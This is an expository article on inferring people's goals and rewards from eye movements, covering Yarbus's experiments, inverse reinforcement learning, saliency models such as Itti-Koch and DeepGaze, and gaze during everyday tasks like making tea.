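# Inferring a person's reward from gaze and behaviour, and the limits of saliency models for task-driven attention

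## Background: eye movements, tasks and reward

People doing a task look mostly at things the task requires. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, show the eye movements of a person making a peanut butter sandwich, and nearly every look falls on the jar, the knife, the bread or the hands. Eye movements are therefore evidence of what a person is trying to do. Researchers in vision science and machine learning use that evidence, often together with a record of how the person moved, to estimate the person's reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it or wants to avoid it.

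### How the eye samples a scene

Only a small patch of the retina, the fovea, gives sharp vision, so the eye has to move. The fovea covers roughly the area of a thumbnail at arm's length (*Perception and Action in Sports*). Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina*, measured how fast sharpness declines away from the fovea. Thirty-five young adults looked at a mark and reported which way a letter E some distance from it pointed. Compared with the letters that mark normal sight on an eye chart, the typical participant needed the E to be two and a half times as large at 2.5 degrees from the mark and about sixteen times as large at 15 degrees (a degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away).

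A saccade is a fast jump of the eye from one resting place to the next, at up to 500 degrees per second, and vision is poor while it lasts. A fixation is the pause between saccades, usually a few tenths of a second long, in which the eye rests on one place and takes in detail. A scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations. *Scanpath modeling and classification with hidden Markov models* lists the viewer's task among the things that shape a scanpath, along with the viewer's age and culture, the colours, motion and faces in the picture, and mechanical tendencies of the eye, such as a bias towards the centre.

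People never fixate most of a scene, but the parts they don't fixate can still be useful to them. Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, describe classic experiments on figure skating, discus throwing and slalom skiing in which blocking peripheral vision harmed performance more than blocking central vision. A skier may therefore depend on a gate without ever fixating it.

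Most eye trackers today use a camera and shine infrared light at the eye. *RELAY*, a test of one commercial tracker on an artificial eye, explains that the device finds the pupil by its contrast with the iris, and the cornea by the bright spot the light leaves on it. The viewer first looks at a series of points in known places, which the software uses to map the positions of the pupil and the spot to a place on the screen. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* reports that trackers take between about 50 and 2,000 samples a second. *From zero to lab*, a guide to setting up a laboratory, gives their usual accuracy as 0.5 to 1 degree. With an error of that size, a look at one small object can be recorded as a look at its neighbour.

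Software has to find the fixations in the samples by applying thresholds. Tatler, Wade and colleagues (2010), in *Yarbus, eye movements, and vision*, used a program that registers a saccade when the eye moves more than 0.1 degree, at 30 degrees per second or faster, with a sharp enough acceleration, for at least 4 milliseconds. Other thresholds would produce a somewhat different scanpath from the same recording.

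An eye tracker does not record attention either. Attention is overt when people look at what they are attending to, and covert when they attend to one place while looking at another. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study used covert attention to judge a letter while keeping their eyes on a mark elsewhere on a whiteboard, and the experimenters repeated any measurement in which the eyes had strayed towards the letter. Outside the laboratory, gaze and attention usually go together. Beatson and colleagues review experiments in which people watching for changes to a scene missed large ones unless the changed object was near a fixation or was the target of the saccade under way. They also describe evidence that the visual system begins to process a saccade's target before the eye reaches it. Gaze is thus a good but imperfect proxy for attention in much of ordinary life, and Hessels and colleagues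 advise researchers who use it this way to state the assumptions that link the theory to the eye-tracking data.

### One painting, seven questions

The best-known evidence that where people look depends on their task comes from the Soviet researcher Alfred Yarbus. In *Eye Movements During Perception of Complex Objects* (1967), he reported that people viewing a picture looked repeatedly at a few elements, especially faces. Their eyes did not trace outlines or sweep the whole surface more or less evenly, as a layman might suppose.

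For his famous experiment, Yarbus used Ilya Repin's painting *The Unexpected Visitor*, in which a political prisoner comes home to a family not expecting him. One observer looked at it seven times, for three minutes each time. The first viewing came with no question. In the others, the observer had to judge how well off the family was, give the people's ages, guess what they had been doing before the man came in, remember their clothes, remember where the people and objects were, or estimate how long the man had been away. *Disturbances of active visual perception with lesions of the frontal lobes* (Luria, Karpov and Yarbuss, 1966, where "Yarbuss" is another spelling of Yarbus) describes the recording method. A small mirror on the cornea reflected a beam of light onto photosensitive paper, which recorded the eye's path.

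The seven drawings look very different from one another. When asked about ages, the observer looked almost only at the faces and the areas around them; when asked to remember positions, he looked over the entire room. Yarbus also recorded one person viewing the painting repeatedly, a day or two apart. These records resembled each other closely, more so than records from different people, which makes it hard to attribute the effect of the questions to chance. Still, the demonstration relied on one observer, one painting and 21 minutes of viewing with a device attached to the eye. *Task-Dependent Eye-Movement Patterns in Viewing Art* credits the psychologist Guy Buswell with the earlier observation that the directions people get for looking at a picture influence how they perceive it.

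Later researchers repeated the experiment with more people and less discomfort. Tatler and colleagues showed 20 volunteers (two recordings failed) a photograph of Yarbus, with seven adapted instructions in random order and 50 seconds for each. The instructions again changed where people looked. For example, they looked less at the face when asked to remember the clothes. In *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) returned to Repin's painting with 144 participants, who could look for as long as they liked. The researchers divided the painting into seven regions and found that the share of viewing time each region received differed between every pair of tasks. When asked how long the visitor had been away, participants spent more than half of their viewing time on him. All 144 did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity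 with the painting may explain part of these differences, but it cannot explain the similar result with the photograph, where the order varied.

According to *The Changing Landscape*, a review of research on looking at scenes, a later study found that the task changed where people fixated but had little effect on how long their fixations lasted.

### Reward, value and policy

Goals in daily life are more complicated than answering an experimenter's question, because people have several at once, the goals compete, and their rewards come late. To describe these goals mathematically, researchers use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward.

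Suppose a person is carrying a full mug of coffee to a desk. The state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the distance to the desk and how full the mug is. The actions are hurrying and walking carefully. Getting the coffee to the desk has a reward of 10, while spilling it has a reward of −10 and ends the task. Hurrying gets the person there in one step but spills the coffee one time in five, while careful walking takes two steps and never spills. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, reduces a reward for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "nearly always walk carefully when the mug is full".

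The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. For the person with the mug:

Q(start, hurry) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

Q(start, walk carefully) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The first careful step earns nothing by itself. Its value lies entirely in where it leads, and Q takes that into account. In general, if r is the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows,

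Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′).

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs this reasoning backwards. The researcher has a record of what the person did and wants the reward function that would explain it. Since nobody takes the best action every time, the calculation needs a rule that allows for lapses, and the usual one is the softmax:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(η Q(s, a)).

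Better actions are more probable, and η sets by how much. With η at 1, the person with the mug walks carefully 95 per cent of the time. With η at 0.2 this falls to 65 per cent, and at 0 it is 50 per cent. The researcher multiplies these probabilities over all the steps of the record to get the likelihood of the record under one proposed reward function. The researcher then tries other reward functions, recalculating Q for each, and keeps the one under which the record is most likely.

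All this assumes that the person knows the state. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, point out that this is true in chess, where players can see all the pieces, but not in almost all physical activities. People don't know exactly how fast they are walking or how far away the next foothold is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models how a person acts, step by step, without knowing the state exactly. It still includes a true state, actions and rewards, but the person gets only noisy observations and uses them to form a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world. The person updates this belief with each new observation and chooses actions based only on it.

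In such a model, looking is an action like any other. It takes time and effort, and it makes the belief more accurate. Rothkopf and Hayhoe observe that walkers on flat ground often look far ahead, since memory and a rare glance are enough to place their feet. On rough ground, walkers slow down and look at the terrain close by, on average about a second and a half ahead of their steps. Rothkopf and Hayhoe also describe a search task that shows why Q matters for gaze too. Participants had either one or two saccades to find a target in an irregular shape that was too large to take in with one fixation. When they had two, they aimed the first at a place that was worse for a single look but let the second look cover more of the shape. A model that planned both saccades together predicted their gaze better than any model that picked the best next look each time.

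### The forward and the inverse question

Research on gaze and goals divides over the direction in which it reasons. The forward question asks where a person with a given goal will look. The inverse question asks what goal or reward explains where a person looked and what the person did. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | looks) ∝ P(looks | goal) × P(goal).

A forward model supplies the first factor on the right, but a good forward model does not necessarily settle the inverse question. The inverse answer depends on how the probability of the looks differs from one goal to another, and a model can predict looking very well from what all the goals have in common. In the experiment with the photograph, the part of the portrait had an effect of 0.86 on viewing time (in partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1), while the way the instruction shifted viewing between the parts had an effect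 of 0.16. Someone who predicted "the face" every time would have done well under most of the instructions but learned nothing about which one was in force. Saliency models, which score each place in an image by how likely it is to draw the eye, contain no goal. Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011) argue in *Eye guidance in natural vision* that even viewers who look at a picture without instructions choose an agenda of their own, which the experimenter does not know.

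Different goals can also send the eye to the same places. Fačevicová and colleagues found that every pair of their tasks differed on average, but a statistical classifier given the viewing times from a single trial identified the correct task 51.7 per cent of the time. This is far better than chance, which would be one in seven. The classifier often misclassified memorising clothes as judging ages, since both tasks require looking at the people depicted.

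A goal may also leave hardly any trace in gaze. Luria and colleagues showed Repin's painting to a railway worker with a tumour in his right frontal lobe and asked him the same questions. He answered all of them, though rashly, saying for example that he thought the visitor was a soldier back after 20 or 25 years. His eyes stayed around much the same region whatever the question. He is only one patient, with a severe injury, but his case shows that a question can determine a person's answer without directing their gaze.

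Adding a record of actions helps, but not always enough to identify the reward. Suppose the person with the mug walks carefully 95 times in 100. Rewards of 10 for the coffee and −10 for a spill predict this, with η at 1. So do rewards of 2 and −14, and so do rewards of 10 and −15 for someone less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8. All three predict this walk equally well, but their predictions can differ in other situations. In a crowded corridor, where even careful walking spills the coffee one time in five, the first person would still carry the mug, because the trip has an expected value of 5.4. The second would do better to leave it, because the trip is now worth about −1.1. Frequent glances at the rim of the mug may not show which reward is right, since a person has reason to glance at it either from dreading a spill or from being unable to tell how full the mug is.

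## How saliency models work and how well they predict looking at pictures

Saliency models don't include the viewer's goals, so their accuracy at predicting fixations gives some idea of how much looking doesn't depend on what people want.

### The Itti and Koch model

Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur published the most influential saliency model in 1998. It grew out of experiments on visual search. People find a red dot among green dots almost at once, however many green dots there are. They take longer when only a combination of features marks the target, as with a red upright bar among green upright bars and red horizontal ones, and the search time increases with the number of bars. These results suggested that the visual system registers simple features everywhere in a scene at once, and that places whose features differ from their surroundings attract attention.

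The model turns this idea into a calculation, which Tatler and colleagues set out in *Eye guidance in natural vision*. It begins with contrast. For every place in the picture, the program compares the brightness, the colour and the orientation of edges with those of the surroundings, at several scales, so that a small lamp and a large window can both stand out. This yields one contrast map for each of the three features. A weighted sum combines them into a single saliency map:

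saliency = w₁ × brightness contrast + w₂ × colour contrast + w₃ × orientation contrast

Attention then goes to the place with the highest saliency score, a rule known as winner-takes-all. To keep attention from staying there, the program suppresses that place's score for a while, which is called inhibition of return, and picks the highest score among the rest.

Suppose a model scores each object in a photograph of an office from 0 to 1 for contrast in brightness, colour and orientation, and averages the three scores to get its saliency. A window scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, a red mug 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, and a grey keyboard 0.2, 0 and 0.4. Their saliencies are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so the model predicts that attention goes to the window, then the mug, then the keyboard, and returns to the window once the suppression there has worn off. It predicts the same order for someone who came in to use the keyboard,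 because the scores depend only on contrast.

On simple displays, the model behaves much as people do. It selects an odd dot at the first step, and it takes more steps to find a target defined by a combination of features when there are more distractors. Tatler and colleagues point out that such models were originally meant to explain how things capture attention. Researchers later used them for the more ambitious task of predicting eye movements over photographs.

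### Scoring a map against fixations

Researchers usually score a saliency map by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) defines it as the probability that the map ranks a place someone fixated above a comparison place. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

Suppose a map gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three places that people fixated, and scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to four comparison places that the researcher picked. Pairing each fixated place with each comparison place makes 12 pairs. The first fixated place outranks all four comparison places, the second outranks three and the third outranks two. The map therefore ranks 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. The researcher can also calculate the AUC by setting a threshold and counting the fixated places above it (hits) and the comparison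 places above it (false alarms). Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of the hit rate against the false alarm rate, and the area under that curve is also 0.75.

Tatler and colleagues reported that contrast-based models had AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.65 on photographs. An AUC of 0.6 means that, given a fixated place and a non-fixated one, the map rates the fixated place as more salient 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With thousands of fixations, even this small advantage is statistically significant, and many studies had reported that fixated places were more salient than others without examining the size of the difference.

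Predictors that ignore what is in the picture can do better than saliency models. People tend to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows, and Tatler and colleagues cite an estimate that this centre bias accounts for 34 to 56 per cent of eye movements. The bias arises only partly because photographers put their subjects in the middle. *The Changing Landscape* describes an experiment in which the centre of the screen and the centre of the scene each had an effect. People also have motor biases. They make short saccades more often than long ones, and horizontal saccades are the most common when they view pictures. In a 2009 study by Tatler and Benjamin Vincent, these motor biases alone predicted fixations better than saliency did.

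Centre bias also distorts the AUC. If the researcher draws comparison points evenly from the whole frame, most of them lie further from the centre than the fixations do, so a blank map with a blurred spot in the middle scores highly. A common remedy is to draw the comparison points from fixations on other pictures, which share the bias. The score then measures only how well the map predicts what is specific to this picture.

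### Models trained on recorded fixations

Itti and Koch chose their features in advance, but later researchers used recordings of eye movements to find out which features matter. The most successful models of this sort are the DeepGaze family, developed by Matthias Kümmerer, Matthias Bethge and others at the University of Tübingen. They start from a neural network already trained for another purpose, such as recognising objects. Parts of this network respond to faces, animals or lettering as well as to edges and colours. A second, much smaller network converts these responses into a score for each place in the picture. Only the smaller network needs training on fixations, which is a great advantage because a typical collection of eye movements covers only about a thousand pictures.

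*Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) describes DeepGaze MSDB, the newest DeepGaze model for still pictures. The program resizes the picture several times and passes each version through two existing networks, CLIP, which is good at the general content of a scene, and DINOv2, which is good at precise local detail. It averages their responses over the sizes, and a small network with 26,460 adjustable numbers turns the averages into one score per place. The program then blurs the scores, adds the centre bias and converts the result into probabilities that sum to 1 over the picture. Training sets the adjustable numbers to make the recorded fixations as probable as possible.

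A model that gives probabilities can be scored more strictly than by AUC, which depends only on the order of the places. Information gain is the average, over all fixations, of

log₂ (probability under the model ÷ probability under the centre bias alone).

A gain of 1 bit per fixation means that the model typically gives a fixated place twice the probability that the centre bias does. Unlike AUC, this measure penalises overconfident predictions.

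The standard website for comparing saliency models is the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* (Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues). Its best-known test, MIT300, uses 300 indoor and outdoor scenes that 39 people viewed for three seconds each without instructions. The organisers withhold the fixations, so nobody can train a model on them. The table gives AUCs from an older copy of the benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300*, plus the newest model and the newest human ceiling from *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026).

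| Predictor | AUC on MIT300 |
|---|---|
| Itti and Koch, one implementation | 0.543 |
| Itti and Koch, another implementation | 0.781 |
| Centre bias alone | 0.783 |
| Graph-Based Visual Saliency | 0.806 |
| DeepGaze I | 0.843 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.873 |
| DeepGaze IIE | 0.883 |
| DeepGaze MSDB | 0.894 |
| Other viewers of the same picture, older estimate | 0.898 |
| Other viewers of the same picture, 2026 estimate | 0.905 |

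The gap between the two versions of Itti and Koch's model is larger than the improvement from the centre bias to DeepGaze MSDB. When the comparison places come from fixations on other pictures, the two versions score 0.536 and 0.632, so more than half of the gap is probably due to the second version's stronger preference for the centre. Even a model trained on fixations can fail to beat the centre bias. In the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's results for CAT2000, a harder collection that includes cartoons and fractals, the centre bias scores 0.845 and a 2009 model trained on fixations scores 0.843.

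The last two rows of the table give estimates of the best score any single map could get, given that people differ. Researchers estimate this ceiling by predicting each viewer's fixations from those of everyone else who saw the picture. DeepGaze MSDB had passed the ceiling calculated by the older method on two of the benchmark's three collections, which meant that the ceiling was too low. With few viewers per picture, a map of their fixations has gaps where another viewer may well look. Agrawal and colleagues filled these gaps by mixing in the centre bias and the predictions of DeepGaze MSDB itself. Including the model's predictions makes the ceiling unlikely to fall below the model's own score, but they tested every prediction on a viewer whose fixations were left out of the map. On the new estimate, the model captures 1.26 of the 1.45 available bits on MIT300, and between 87 and 94 per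 cent of the available bits on all three collections.

Predicting where viewers in general will look is nearly solved for photographs that people view for a few seconds without instructions. The largest remaining errors are on paintings, on things that matter only because of their context, and on text. The model predicted that people would look at large, eye-catching lettering when they were reading an artist's name on a small ticket. Film is much further from solved. The strong video model that Agrawal and colleagues tested gets 1.91 bits per fixation out of an estimated 3.05.

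The high scores also depend on testing a model under conditions like those of its training. Kümmerer and colleagues found that a model trained on one dataset lost more than 40 per cent of its information gain on another. Training on four other datasets still left more than half of that loss. Most of the remaining loss disappeared when they adjusted fewer than 20 parameters, such as the strength of the centre bias and the spread of fixations around an object, to suit the new dataset. About 50 pictures were enough for this adjustment. They think these parameters depend largely on how the experimenters showed the pictures.

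In Sirotkina's study, 2,993 American adults looked at news images at home while a webcam recorded their gaze. A map with only a blurred spot in the middle had an AUC of 0.715, higher than DeepGaze IIE (0.692) and five other models. Webcams are imprecise, but the centre map also scored higher among the tenth of viewers with the most precise recordings. With the centre bias removed, DeepGaze IIE scored 0.534 and the centre map 0.502. A map made from the gaze of 256 other viewers scored only 0.547, so there was little beyond the centre bias for any model to predict.

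A saliency map does not predict the order of fixations. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer, 2026) does so with a vision-language model, a large network trained on pictures and text together. The model predicts each fixation's distance across and down the picture from the picture itself and all earlier fixations. On a collection of 1,003 photographs it gains 2.18 bits per fixation, against 1.49 for the previous DeepGaze scanpath model, even when that earlier model has the larger vision network. Shuffling people's fixations left the early ones about as predictable as before but made the later ones much harder to predict, so where people look after the first moments depends on where they have already looked. Users can also give the model a written description of the viewer's task, which takes it beyond saliency as Itti and Koch conceived it.

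### The critique of 2011

Tatler and colleagues wrote *Eye guidance in natural vision* when contrast-based models dominated the field. Their most basic objection was that a correlation between contrast and fixations does not show that contrast moves the eyes. Objects usually differ from their background in brightness and colour, so people who look at objects for other reasons will also look at high contrast. If contrast were the cause, its effect should persist when the task changes, but in several experiments it disappeared when viewers had a specific task. When people walked through a virtual environment, a contrast-based model mostly predicted fixations on background that they hardly looked at.

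Onat, Açık and colleagues (2014), in *The Contributions of Image Content and Behavioral Relevancy to Overt Attention*, found evidence for this objection. They recorded where 48 people looked in pictures of landscapes, city scenes, fractals and visual noise. They asked other people to click on the parts they found most interesting in all the pictures except the noise. The clicks predicted fixations much better than any of 15 visual features or any pair of them. The features were also most strongly associated with fixations in the places that people had found interesting.

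In 2008 Wolfgang Einhäuser and colleagues reported that the positions of objects predict fixations better than contrast does. Ali Borji, Dicky Sihite and Itti, defending saliency, reanalysed the same data in 2013 and concluded that objects were not the better predictor. A group including Einhäuser replied in 2015 that objects do dominate. They found that people tend to look at the middle of an object, whereas contrast is usually strongest at its edges. This supports the view that people aim saccades at objects, though contrast may still help them find the objects.

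Another objection concerned free viewing, which researchers had treated as looking without a task. Tatler and colleagues replied that viewers bring an agenda of their own, and the way experimenters run such studies gives this some support. Kümmerer and colleagues mention that experimenters commonly tell "free" viewers that they will have to recognise the pictures later, to keep them engaged. One of the five datasets used for DeepGaze MSDB comes from an experiment in which people had to spot repeated pictures, and the researchers count the first viewing of each picture as free. A model trained on such data predicts where the people in the experiment look on average when they expect a memory test or have chosen some purpose of their own.

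The critique also pointed out that Itti and Koch's model analyses the whole picture equally sharply, although people see sharply only where they are looking. When researchers blurred the pictures as the retina does, the saliency maps changed greatly and no longer picked out objects in photographs. The model also makes longer saccades than people do, because its winner-takes-all rule selects the location with the highest score however far away it is. Its inhibition of return discourages it from going back to places it has just fixated, but people looking at photographs go back to such places about as readily as they go anywhere else. Tatler and colleagues compared the model with a person who made 129 fixations while looking at one scene for a minute. Unlike the person, the model repeatedly cycled through a few places.

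A saliency map also doesn't predict how long fixations last, even though they last longer when people need more information from a place. Sirotkina found that museum visitors aged 75 and over fixated about 23 per cent longer than visitors aged 19 to 34, but a single map predicted where each group looked with about equal accuracy. Pictures in experiments also appear all at once, unlike real surroundings, and the first few fixations after they appear may follow different rules from later ones.

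Tatler and colleagues accepted that some of these faults could be repaired. By 2011, some models already blurred the periphery, gave more weight to features of the search target, or added knowledge of where in a scene the target was likely to be. Itti and Koch had acknowledged from the start that their model left out higher-level influences.

The trained models overcome the weak prediction that critics complained of, largely by using the objects, faces and text that the critics said were missing. They also model the centre bias explicitly. DeepGaze3.5-VL accounts for the order of fixations, and its developers show that it can handle durations too. Because it takes earlier fixations into account, it can also reproduce people's preference for short saccades without an explicit model of the retina. DeepGaze MSDB allows for how large the picture looked to its viewers but still analyses every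 part of it equally sharply. The objection about cause remains, because a network fitted to fixations will use anything in the picture that correlates with them, whether or not it causes the eye movements.

### Meaning maps

John Henderson and Taylor Hayes devised a direct test of whether contrast or meaning guides the eye, described in *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019). They cut photographs into small overlapping circles of two sizes and paid people online to rate how meaningful each circle was, without showing them the scene it came from. They then averaged the ratings at each point and smoothed the result to make a meaning map, in the same format as a saliency map.

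In the first study, people looked at scenes for 12 seconds each to prepare for questions about their memory of the scene or how much they liked it. Meaning maps and saliency maps both predicted where people looked, but the maps also resembled each other. After the researchers removed from each map what the other could account for, only the meaning map still predicted fixations. They got the same result when they weighted fixations by duration, and again when people described the scenes aloud.

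Henderson and colleagues then tried tasks that should have favoured saliency, asking people to rate a scene's brightness or count its bright patches. Meaning still predicted fixations, and saliency still added nothing. They conclude that meaning guides attention whether or not the task calls for it. This matters for inferring goals from gaze, because people often looked at meaningful places that did not help them count bright patches.

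In 2021 Marek Pedziwiatr and colleagues, including Kümmerer and Bethge, challenged meaning maps, finding that DeepGaze II predicted fixations better. They also found that people looked differently at objects that did not belong in a scene, but that neither meaning maps nor DeepGaze II reflected this change. They concluded that both were insensitive to meaning.

Comparing meaning maps with DeepGaze II gives little evidence about what guides the eye, because DeepGaze II was fitted to fixations and the meaning maps were not. Henderson and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that such networks may be good engineering but are poor psychology, because people do not learn where to look by studying other people's fixations. The result with misplaced objects is stronger evidence against meaning maps. Henderson and colleagues can reply that they measured only the meaning of each patch by itself,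 and in 2019 they had proposed further ratings for meaning in context and for relevance to a goal. But people looking at a scene see each patch in context. The studies give good reason to doubt that contrast alone guides the eye, but weaker reason to think that ratings of isolated patches capture the meaning that guides it.

### Searching a picture

Saliency predicts where people look much less well when they have something to look for. In *Quantifying task-related gaze*, Walter, Freeman and Bex (2024) had 40 students look at ten scenes while imagining doing one of two tasks in each. In a kitchen, for example, they imagined either making a cup of tea or unloading the dishwasher. For each task, the researchers used a language model to build a map that scored every object by how closely its name was related to the words of the task. People's gaze fitted the map for their own task better than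 the map for the other one. A saliency map of the kitchen would be the same for both tasks, so it could not be used to tell which one a person had in mind.

The same students then searched 100 scenes for a named object, which was present in half of them. The researchers calculated saliency with Graph-Based Visual Saliency, a model in the tradition of Itti and Koch, and compared it with a map of how closely each object was related to the kind of scene. The saliency of the places the students looked at fell over successive fixations, and after three or four it no longer reliably predicted where they looked. How closely the fixated objects were related to the scene stayed level.

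Part of the fall may be an artefact. The target's name appeared in the middle of the screen for two seconds before each scene, so people started there, and this saliency model gives higher values to the middle. Walter and colleagues also found that which map predicted gaze better depended on the score used. The relatedness map had the higher average score at fixated places, but the saliency map had the higher AUC. Nearly everything in a kitchen is related to kitchens, so the relatedness map is high almost everywhere, including the many places people never looked at. By both scores, the relatedness map predicted gaze less well when people searched for an absent object that was only loosely related to the scene, such as a bucket in a kitchen. The researchers therefore put more weight on this difference than on which map predicted gaze better.

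Stronger models showed a similar decline in other experiments. *Disentangling top-down vs. bottom-up and low-level vs. high-level influences on eye movements* (2018) tested several, including DeepGaze II, on people searching for targets. Without adjustment, the models beat chance only for the first and second fixations, when the centre bias influenced gaze. At most other times, they did worse than a uniform map. Refitting the link between saliency and fixations to the search data helped, but the models still explained only a tiny fraction of where people looked. In *Modeling human visual search*, Sclar, Bujia and colleagues (2020) found that the best saliency maps predicted the first fixations of a search in natural scenes well, then fell to chance. They used the maps as the starting guess for a model that updates its belief about the target's location after each fixation.

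Saliency may be a reasonable starting guess in visual search. The conference abstract *Salience bias during visual search in natural scenes* reports that salient places attracted people's first fixations most strongly, and that this effect weakened as people turned to places resembling the target. Yet going by saliency alone still found targets more often than chance in natural scenes. In classic laboratory displays, by contrast, experimenters often deliberately make the most conspicuous item irrelevant, which gives people a reason to ignore it.

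## Where people look while they act

Someone searching a photograph only has to find something, but someone making tea also has to reach, pour and carry, and must look at the right place in time for each movement.

### Making tea and sandwiches

*The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities* (Land, Mennie and Rusted, 1999) reports a study of three people who each made a cup of tea in a small university kitchen. A headband camera filmed the view ahead and one eye, and a second camera filmed the person from across the room. The participants had seen the kitchen once before, but the kettle, teapot and other items had since been moved, so they had to do some searching. The researchers went through about 36,000 frames, noting what each person was looking at and what their hands were doing.

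While making tea, people looked mostly at the objects they were handling. Fewer than 5 per cent of their fixations while handling an object went to irrelevant parts of the scene. On average, they looked at an object 0.56 seconds before they began to reach for it, and looked to the next object 0.61 seconds before they had finished with the current one. Making tea feels automatic, and the participants were not aware of supervising it so closely.

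Land and colleagues could identify the purpose of about a third of the fixations on objects. In these, people located things they would need later, such as the milk; directed a hand by looking at the place it was about to reach; guided two objects together, such as the kettle and its lid, by looking at or between them; or checked things, such as whether the water had reached the right level. In one participant's first task, filling the kettle and switching it on, 32 of 80 fixations clearly served one of these purposes, and about 25 more had a looser connection with the task. In most of the rest, the participant was exploring parts of objects that they were not using at that moment. Fixations on relevant objects are therefore much more common than fixations with a known purpose.

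People also did a good deal without looking. They rarely looked at their own hands, or again at an object once they were holding it. One participant adjusted the flow from the tap several times while watching only the water going into the kettle, and lifted the lid off the teapot by touch while looking around the room. Judging the tap's importance by how long people looked at it would therefore underestimate it.

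The results are similar for sandwich making. Tatler and colleagues report that before people start, they look about equally often at things they will need and things they won't. Once they start, nearly all their fixations are on things they need. The same objects are on the table in both periods, so contrast cannot easily explain the change. When people cut the sandwich, they fixate the point where the knife will first touch the bread, then move their gaze along the line of the cut, just ahead of the blade.

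### Just in time and ahead of time

Hayhoe and Ballard, in *Eye movements in natural behavior*, describe this kind of looking as a just-in-time strategy, in which people pick up information when the task requires it instead of storing it in advance. In Pelz's experiments on copying patterns of coloured blocks, reported in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, people preferred to look back at the model pattern repeatedly, although people can easily memorise several blocks at once. Pelz concludes that holding the pattern in memory takes more effort than moving the eyes, and that people balance the two. If so, how often people look at the model pattern depends on how hard it is to remember as well as on how much they care about copying it correctly.

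The information people take from a look can be very narrow. Hayhoe and Ballard describe an experiment in which people sorted virtual bricks of two heights onto conveyor belts. Sometimes the program changed a brick's height while a person was carrying it. People rarely noticed when height had no bearing on the sorting. They noticed more often when they needed the height both to pick a brick and to choose its belt than when they needed it only to pick the brick. Some people missed the change while looking straight at the brick. In all these cases, an eye tracker would have recorded a fixation on a relevant object, but not whether the person was using the brick's height.

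People sometimes look at an object that they won't need until a later step. This is called a look-ahead fixation if they look elsewhere at least once before using the object, which excludes the ordinary glance half a second before a reach. *Visual memory and motor planning in a natural task*, a 2003 study of sandwich making by Mary Hayhoe and colleagues, found that much of what people did needed little memory of the scene, but that their eye and hand movements also showed planning over a few seconds.

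Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, studied such looks in 23 people putting up a two-person tent on a university lawn, a longer and less familiar job than making tea. About 35 per cent of the look-ahead fixations came in the 10 seconds before the person handled the object, and 75 per cent in the 100 seconds before. Three quarters were on objects that the person used within the next five steps. People often looked at the same object several times before using it, perhaps because their memory of it faded. Consistent with this, one participant in the tea study needed three saccades to find the sweetener he had last seen 68 seconds earlier, but when he put it back after 5 seconds, he looked straight at its original place on the shelf.

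Look-ahead fixations make it harder to infer a goal from a single look, because the look may relate to something the person will do minutes later, or to no plan at all. Sullivan and colleagues, who only observed people, acknowledge that someone may look at a tent pole because it stands out, or because it will matter at some point, without planning anything. Other experiments make it unlikely that all such looks happen by chance. In one that Sullivan and colleagues cite, people who came into a bathroom to wash their hands made nearly three times as many look-ahead fixations as people who came to fill a cup.

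### Looking at empty places

Two fixations in the tea study that at first seemed irrelevant were on an empty spot where the participant was about to put the kettle lid. People making sandwiches also look at an empty spot on the counter before they put something down there.

In ball games, people look at places the ball has not yet reached. Hayhoe and Ballard describe a study by Land and Peter McLeod, who recorded three cricketers of different ability. The batsmen watched the ball leave the bowler's hand, then made a saccade to where they expected it to bounce. The more skilled batsmen looked there about 100 milliseconds earlier than the less skilled. The target may not always be the bounce point. *Predictive eye movements when hitting a bouncing ball* tested 23 novices who tried to hit tennis balls in virtual reality. The novices made predictive saccades in two thirds of the trials, but aimed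 several degrees above the bounce point. Novices facing virtual tennis balls may behave differently from practised batsmen, but both groups looked ahead of the ball.

No map calculated from the current image alone can reliably predict such looks. Suppose a single frame shows a ball leaving a bowler's hand horizontally, two metres above the ground. The ball will bounce after about 0.64 seconds, about 13 metres away if it travels at 20 metres per second and about 19 metres away at 30 metres per second. A good batsman looks at a different place for each speed, but the frame is the same, so any map made from it is too. A model given several frames could estimate the ball's speed and do better.

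More frames would help less with the kettle lid, because the missing information is in the person's plan. The best that any map can do is to average over the plans that are consistent with the image:

best score for a place = the sum, over all plans, of P(plan | image) × P(look at the place | image, plan).

If people put the lid down on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the best map based on the image alone gives each spot a probability of one half. A model given the plan could assign the correct spot a probability of 1, a gain of 1 bit for each such look. A map based on contrast would do worse than the best map, because the two spots have much the same contrast as the rest of the bare worktop. The image sometimes shows the plan, for example when the hand is already moving left, but people usually look before the hand moves, so this clue tends to come too late to predict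 the look.

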